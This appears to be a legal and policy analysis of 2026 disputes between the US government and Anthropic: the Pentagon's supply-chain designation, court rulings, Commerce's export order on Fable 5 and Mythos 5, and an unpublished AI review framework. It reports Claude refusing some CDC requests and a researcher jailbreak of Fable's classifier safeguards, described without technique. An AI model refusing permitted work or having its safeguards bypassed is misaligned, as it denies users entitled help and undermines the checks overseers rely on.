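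The remaining issue was whether Anthropic could be trusted. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when it dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that this did not meet section 3252's definition of supply-chain risk, which she read as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

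She also found that the department had skipped its own safeguards. Michael wrote the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence, although he was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work, but the record described none that he had considered.

### Retaliation and prior notice

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its protected speech. The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without commenting publicly. It had acted only after the refusal and had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism.

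Lin did not believe this explanation. The government had recorded no supply-chain concern during the two years Anthropic's restrictions applied. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology, and Michael's memo repeatedly cited Anthropic's public statements. The punishment also went well beyond military systems. Trump's order covered agencies with no security role, and the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

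Lin's argument about poisoned models is weaker. She took the government's fear of them as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms. But Hegseth had offered on February 24 not to designate the company if it accepted them, and Lin herself thought that officials might have quietly made a deal after punishing it in public, so Anthropic's refusal clearly mattered. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation, because a department that only disliked a supplier's terms could have stopped buying from it.

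Lin applied the *Mathews* balancing test to the due process claim and relied on the D.C. Circuit's nine-day-old *Hesai* ruling. The designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns. The government pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth, but that growth came after Lin had blocked the measures.

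Lin concluded that the department should have told Anthropic its concerns and heard the reply before acting. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing. Had it been told earlier, it could have corrected the mistake about backdoors immediately. Lin accepted that a real emergency could justify acting first, but found that the government had not shown one.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

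The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work and contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon jobs. Other agencies could keep using it, and so could contractors for their other work.

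On June 3 the department reconsidered and reaffirmed its decision, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision, and the court joined the two cases. (An export-control order on two of Anthropic's models, also in June, was a separate action.)

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk that section 4713 covers. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company has trained Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, and to follow a written "constitution" of broader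 principles. Katsas cited Anthropic's leaders, who describe this training as giving Claude values and a character.

Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation. This concern differs from a similar claim that the government had dropped in California. Michael had feared that people at Anthropic would interfere with a model in use, whereas Katsas was concerned that the model might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it, without any further action by the company.

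The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It considered the process sufficient because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company respond. It found no retaliation because the department had acted over Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, not its support for more AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. The split was already visible at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, and Henderson strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

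### A case without secret evidence

Neither court seems to have received any classified evidence. In California, the government filed the entire administrative record on the public docket. Lin noted that the government had submitted nothing to suggest that sensitive information had prevented it from giving Anthropic notice. The D.C. Circuit docket entries that Clearinghouse lists up to late August include no sealed or classified filing.

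The government could easily have classified Michael's memo and shown it only to Judge Lin. Lin then could not have learned from Anthropic that the company cannot access a model after delivering it, and Michael would have had less reason to drop his claim about a shutdown in combat, which he dropped a week after swearing to it.

Openness helped the government too. Katsas relied on Anthropic's own testimony and documents in his reasoning about trained-in values, and anyone can now judge whether those values make Claude unsuitable for military work. Anthropic complains that the judges got the law and the facts wrong in the September ruling, and it can argue this in detail, whereas DJI can't contest the blacked-out pages in its own file that way.

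### Why the two courts disagreed

The conflict comes partly from differences between the statutes. The one Lin applied requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while the one Katsas applied requires only "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. An American supplier with no wish to harm the country fits the second description more easily.

The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's decision about its own supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary choice of supplier. It also had before it the June decision, which Lin did not review and which the department made after giving Anthropic a chance to object.

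The core evidence was much the same, though. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court took the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, evidently Michael's. Both courts also seem to have considered the same two incidents.

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had blocked government tasks "on more than one occasion", and this was presumably one of them.

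In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a remark to a software vendor. Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. According to Katsas, the incident left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

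Lin and Katsas disagreed mostly about how much to defer to the department. Lin asked whether the evidence gave any concrete reason to suspect sabotage. Katsas asked whether the department could reasonably worry about reliability, and treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job. They differed in the same way over urgency. Both of Hegseth's letters took effect immediately, and both laws gave Anthropic some chance to object later. Lin wanted evidence that the department could not have waited, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that it could act first.

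The government's best argument, as the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts it, is that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do. Testing can't cover every situation in a war, and judges are poorly placed to decide how much uncertainty a commander should accept.

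Anthropic's best answer is that the military can avoid this risk by not buying Claude. Amodei had offered to help with that, and Lin's ruling allowed the department to do so. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules might not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. But Michael had not raised that problem in his memo, and Lin thought existing subcontractor rules could deal with it.

The timing also counts against the claim of urgency. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April the White House was discussing joint work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model. The six months alone prove little, because a military can depend on a product while it looks for a replacement. It is harder to see why officials could not give Anthropic a week to answer a four-page memo before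 they acted.

Other AI developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If an open design choice of this kind counts as "manipulating" a product, as the majority's reading of section 4713 could allow, the secretary could exclude almost any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The criticism seems fair, since the neighbouring words in the statute concern sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after using "an adversary" in the older law, and the majority had reason to think the change meant something.

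### The appeals

In April the government appealed Lin's preliminary ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported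 Anthropic in court, warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

Courts rarely grant petitions for a hearing by the full court. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

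## The export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's designation in two courts, the Commerce Department effectively took the company's two newest AI models off the market with a short letter on June 12, 2026. It withdrew the export controls eighteen days later. The Pentagon's reasons had become public because Anthropic sued, but this time Anthropic negotiated instead, and the Commerce Department did not publish its evidence.

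### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block the model from answering requests that look dangerous. The American government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test those safeguards before the launch. According to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government had approved the release.

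Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around part of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and senior officials heard about it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required the company to have a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Within hours it had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

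Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that. On June 26 Lutnick let named partners use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable. He also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the restrictions, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

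### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, so American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But an online service usually knows roughly where its customers are and how they pay, and neither reveals nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off an American in Paris while letting through a Canadian in Texas.

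Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so the company shut down the whole service. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept the service open to Americans, perhaps by starting with large employers that could vouch for their staff. The June 26 letter avoided the problem by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

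The shutdown cut off people with no plausible link to a hostile government. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Fable and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on June 23, calling the harm to its business "existential".

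### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls are public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes lists of controlled goods, software and technology, and exporters check their products against them. BIS can also privately tell one company, in an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Wider public restrictions often followed.

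Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation on foreign military intelligence that the Bureau of Industry and Security created in 2021 to carry out the Act, as it explained in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

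That regulation, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS require a licence if there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS must tell the company that it needs a licence because of this risk, but the regulation does not require BIS to name a suspected user, describe its evidence or hear from the company first.

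Lutnick's letter contained little more than that minimum. He cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence, but did not mention cybersecurity or explain how a foreign army might use the models. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but BIS reviews such applications "with a presumption of denial". The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military intelligence users involved, which would be difficult for a company that knew of none and had been told of none by the government.

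The Act also protects these letters from most of the challenges that worked for other companies. Xiaomi and WuXi won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which also normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from that requirement and from the law's provisions on judicial review. The 1979 export law already exempted Commerce's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major one to do so.

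A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Under *Ralls*, Anthropic might have claimed a right to see the unclassified evidence. The government would probably have answered that nobody has a vested right to export, though that answer is weaker for customers inside the United States.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the Export Control Reform Act requires for controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy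 departments do review licence applications, so an application can get more scrutiny inside the government than the letter that made the licence necessary.

### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic refused, he said, so the administration reluctantly used export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports similar criticism from an unnamed senior official.

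On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed led to the order. In its view, the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

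On June 30, after two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The evidence favours Anthropic in this factual dispute. The government and Amazon both had the report, and neither publicly contradicted Anthropic's test results, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious commercial interest in calling the problem minor. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly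 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Its June 12 statement doesn't mention being asked to. Reuters' source said the government contacted the company that same day, so the argument may have lasted only a few hours. If so, the "refusal" could mean that Anthropic wouldn't withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people within hours of being contacted. Over the next two weeks, it did train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

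The risk of a more serious jailbreak gave officials a better argument than the flaws themselves. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced them that someone would soon find a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's more dangerous abilities. Fable and Mythos share a model, and Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad way around them. An official who knew this might reasonably worry about a minor jailbreak three days after launch.

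Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have the same limitation, so this standard would halt the release of new models across the industry. The end of the dispute also fits the narrower account of the problem, because Lutnick let Fable return to everyone even though the new classifier blocks only one technique and can't rule out a broad jailbreak later. Anthropic's other commitments, which included earlier access for government testers and quick reports of serious jailbreaks, may have partly reassured him.

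Neither account explains why the order covered Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. One possible reason is that a group linked to China had reportedly gained access to Mythos. This would fit the letter's language about military intelligence better than a jailbreak of Fable does. But Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter with the company.

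### Whether remote use is an export

The main legal objection to the order is that giving a user an answer from Fable is neither an export of the model nor a "deemed export". An export sends a controlled item abroad, and a deemed export releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy, stay on the servers.

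BIS's past positions support this objection. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS consistently said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

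In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. The vote suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, which doesn't help the department's case. But Congress sometimes legislates only to remove a doubt.

Commerce has at least two possible replies. The first is about distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability from enough of its answers, then selling access begins to look like transferring the technology.

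The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner an ordinary finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation also requires bulk use, so it might justify limiting how much one customer can ask, but it is a poor reason to stop a foreign nurse from asking a single question.

The second reply is that some answers could be exports. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could include an answer that explains how to build such a tool. This theory seems more promising, but it covers only dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would be justified, if at all, as a precaution in case safeguards fail, so the legal argument would again depend on the disputed facts.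 Lutnick's letter also did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled item that they would help someone build.

Even if Commerce persuaded a court that answering questions releases the model, Anthropic could arguably claim an exemption. The regulations don't cover software that its owner has already made widely available, and on the department's theory, Anthropic had released Fable to the whole world on June 9.

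Commerce had a stronger case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those with direct access to the weights, because giving them the weights probably is a release of technology. But as Rozenshtein points out, Anthropic may have needed some of those employees to fix the safeguards.

Even if remote access can count as an export, the order's worldwide scope is hard to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it worldwide. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The government could reply that a Russian officer can open an account through a company in Portugal. That would support a broad restriction for a few days, while officials worked out whom to exempt. Yet according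 to Gizmodo, Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

### Whether the letter covered ordinary users

Anthropic may have gone further than the letter required. In a clause-by-clause summary, HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transfers that needed a licence. They were taking the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. None of these obviously describes typing a question into a chatbot. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API is the connection that lets other companies' software use the model.)

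On that reading, Anthropic could have left both models online and kept its foreign staff away from the weights. But it would have had to rely on a legal argument, with ninety minutes to act and under threat of prosecution. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even if it did, caution is enough to explain Anthropic's decision.

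Lutnick's second letter indicates that he did mean to restrict remote use. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its central passage, which lifts the licence requirement for the partners named in an annex. The letter also refers to permitting partners "to access" Mythos. They would not have needed that permission if the first letter had not restricted remote access.

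Legion argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, before any court had ruled on either claim. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted, so a judge may never need to decide whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

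### Why only Anthropic

Commerce did not restrict competing models, even though some could find the same flaws, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to do so. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" raised serious questions about whether security was the real motive.

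The evidence of retaliation is weaker here than in the Pentagon case, though the suspicion is understandable. The complaint about Fable came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no obvious reason to hurt the company. The administration restored both models within three weeks, after Anthropic changed its safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on June 26 after talks with the administration, so officials' concern evidently extended beyond one company.

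Hoefer describes two ways of deciding which models to restrict. A government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under this approach, it makes little sense to single out Fable for finding flaws that Kimi could also find, because an attacker would use Kimi instead. Or the government could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The argument for this is that an ability can't be taken back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. But under this approach, officials should have examined every comparable model and restricted those that met the same test.

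The best defence of singling out Anthropic is that Fable contained what Anthropic itself called the strongest hacking ability of any model, and someone had just got past part of its safeguards. That would be a sensible reason to treat Fable differently from GPT-5.5, but it depends on how likely a broader jailbreak was, and the government published no assessment of that.

### What officials disclosed

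The four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 and asked for answers by June 26. They wanted the factual basis for the military intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it, including who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. That day, Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that the government had given no official explanation for the controls.

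Just Security called for public guidance on what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other developers could expect similar orders. The security leaders mainly asked the government to restore the models, because companies were using them to find and fix their own weaknesses. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, told CyberScoop that the public needed confidence that such decisions were "based on the evidence and not on politics".

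Officials disclosed little. The public learned the wording of the first letter because Bloomberg obtained and published it. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He didn't explain what the risks had been or how they had changed. In another post he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though no statute requires government approval for a new AI model.

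At a congressional hearing in July, Kessler declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts could both be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. Publishing even a one-page summary of the centre's findings would have helped to settle the point.

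Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also called the restrictions a step toward objective standards for the whole government. The standards had not appeared by August 3, when five senators wrote to the administration (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and what chance a company would have to see and rebut the case against it. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary".

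The government has not published its basis for the order, and it is not known how much of it was classified. Amazon's report was a private company's research, which would not ordinarily be classified, and Anthropic had apparently read it by the evening of June 12. Intelligence about a Chinese group using Mythos would probably be classified, if it existed. The government's own tests may or may not have been classified. Members of Congress offered to receive classified material, but this shows only that they thought some of the evidence might be classified.

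## Unpublished model rules and private requests to AI developers

The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was a formal order, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over it. Officials can also influence AI developers without an order, by inviting a company to submit its models for review or privately asking it to stop a piece of research. If the company agrees, there is usually no decision that anyone can challenge.

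The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review an agency's final actions, and a request generally isn't one. Officials still can't use threats to get around the Constitution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars a regulator from coercing companies into punishing a group for its speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), however, it held that social media users lacked standing to challenge federal pressure on the platforms because they hadn't shown a clear link between that pressure and the removal of their posts. A customer who lost access to an AI model might never learn that officials had spoken privately with its developer, and would have similar difficulty showing that the conversation led to the loss of access.

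### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Much of the order is about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a way to review new models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). One of the agencies was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own.

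The agencies had to design classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

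They also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- choose those partners together with officials.

The order says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" system. A standard clause also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's determination couldn't sue under it. A due process claim would probably fail too, because a determination under a voluntary programme takes away no legal right, at least on paper. Hesai, by contrast, won its case because the Pentagon's list took away its right to compete for contracts.

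The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies some weaknesses in this design. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the dangers. Companies that take part may have to answer probing questions about how they built and tested their models.

### Who has seen the framework

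The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through it with those companies, Microsoft and others. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and that the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

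Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that one person summarized the definition as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". It was still unclear how a developer should approach the government or who would review its model.

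The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That seems odd for a security review, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company can switch off a closed one. Officials may have thought that the most capable American models were all closed, or that they had no practical way to review open ones.

Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't. So officials are withholding the framework by choice, not because someone has formally found that its release would damage national security.

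In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. "The government has a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its review process, they wrote (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups leading the effort, had already compared AI companies to banks in *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*. Outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation at a bank, and the group thought the same should be true of AI.

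Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a more commercial problem: the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. A large company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, while a start-up has to guess whether its next model will be covered. The start-up may escape the review altogether, especially if its model is open, but it can't know that either.

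The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments.

### Why critics call it licensing

Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order expressly states that it doesn't create one. Reports of the administration's conduct give the label some support. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice the developers used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, though Commerce Secretary Lutnick had recently used the word "approve" about Fable 5.

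VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but didn't name them or explain what a rejection involved. If the report is right, the government already makes the decisions a licensing agency would make.

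The framework still differs from a licensing system, since a developer that ignored it and released its model would break no law that the order creates. But a developer might prefer licensing in some ways, because licensing laws usually set criteria and deadlines and let a company appeal if it loses. A company that gives way to an informal objection gets none of these protections, and the public doesn't find out about the objection.

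### The administration's case for confidentiality

The White House has said little publicly about why it won't release the framework. Officials told reporters that they had finished the framework on time and were working with industry on next steps. The order itself provides better arguments for confidentiality.

Publishing the tests would reveal to foreign hackers which techniques worry the NSA most, and perhaps which ones it can't yet stop. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Companies will be reluctant to hand over unreleased models if their trade secrets might leak, which is why the order requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. An unpublished framework is also easier to change, which officials may need to do often while models improve this quickly.

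These are good reasons to keep the tests and the companies' files secret, but they don't explain why a small developer can't find out which kinds of model the framework covers, whom to contact, or how to dispute a result. Trump published the 30-day review period in June, and nobody has suggested that publishing it helped foreign hackers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on advanced AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden work on AI models almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, since he oversees the agency. VandeHei also thought the NSA was the only federal agency with the staff and skills to attack the best models in tests and to deal with a sudden failure of encryption.

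Emil Michael, who wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, is a member of the task force. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, no developer could dismiss that threat as empty. Officials may get what they want from the threat alone, without sending a letter that a court could review.

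Governments often remind companies of their legal powers, which is fine when a company is refusing to do something the law requires, but participation in the framework is supposed to be voluntary. Export controls exist to keep technology away from adversaries, and a company's refusal to cooperate doesn't make its model any more dangerous in Chinese hands. Michael's openness may even help a developer that sues, because a public threat is good evidence of coercion.

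### The cryptography request

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Someone who found a fast enough method could read private messages or forge digital signatures. Engineers would have to replace the encryption, because they can't patch a weakness in the mathematics. Post-quantum cryptography already offers replacements, which rely on different problems and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

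VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private conversations had been going on since the summer.

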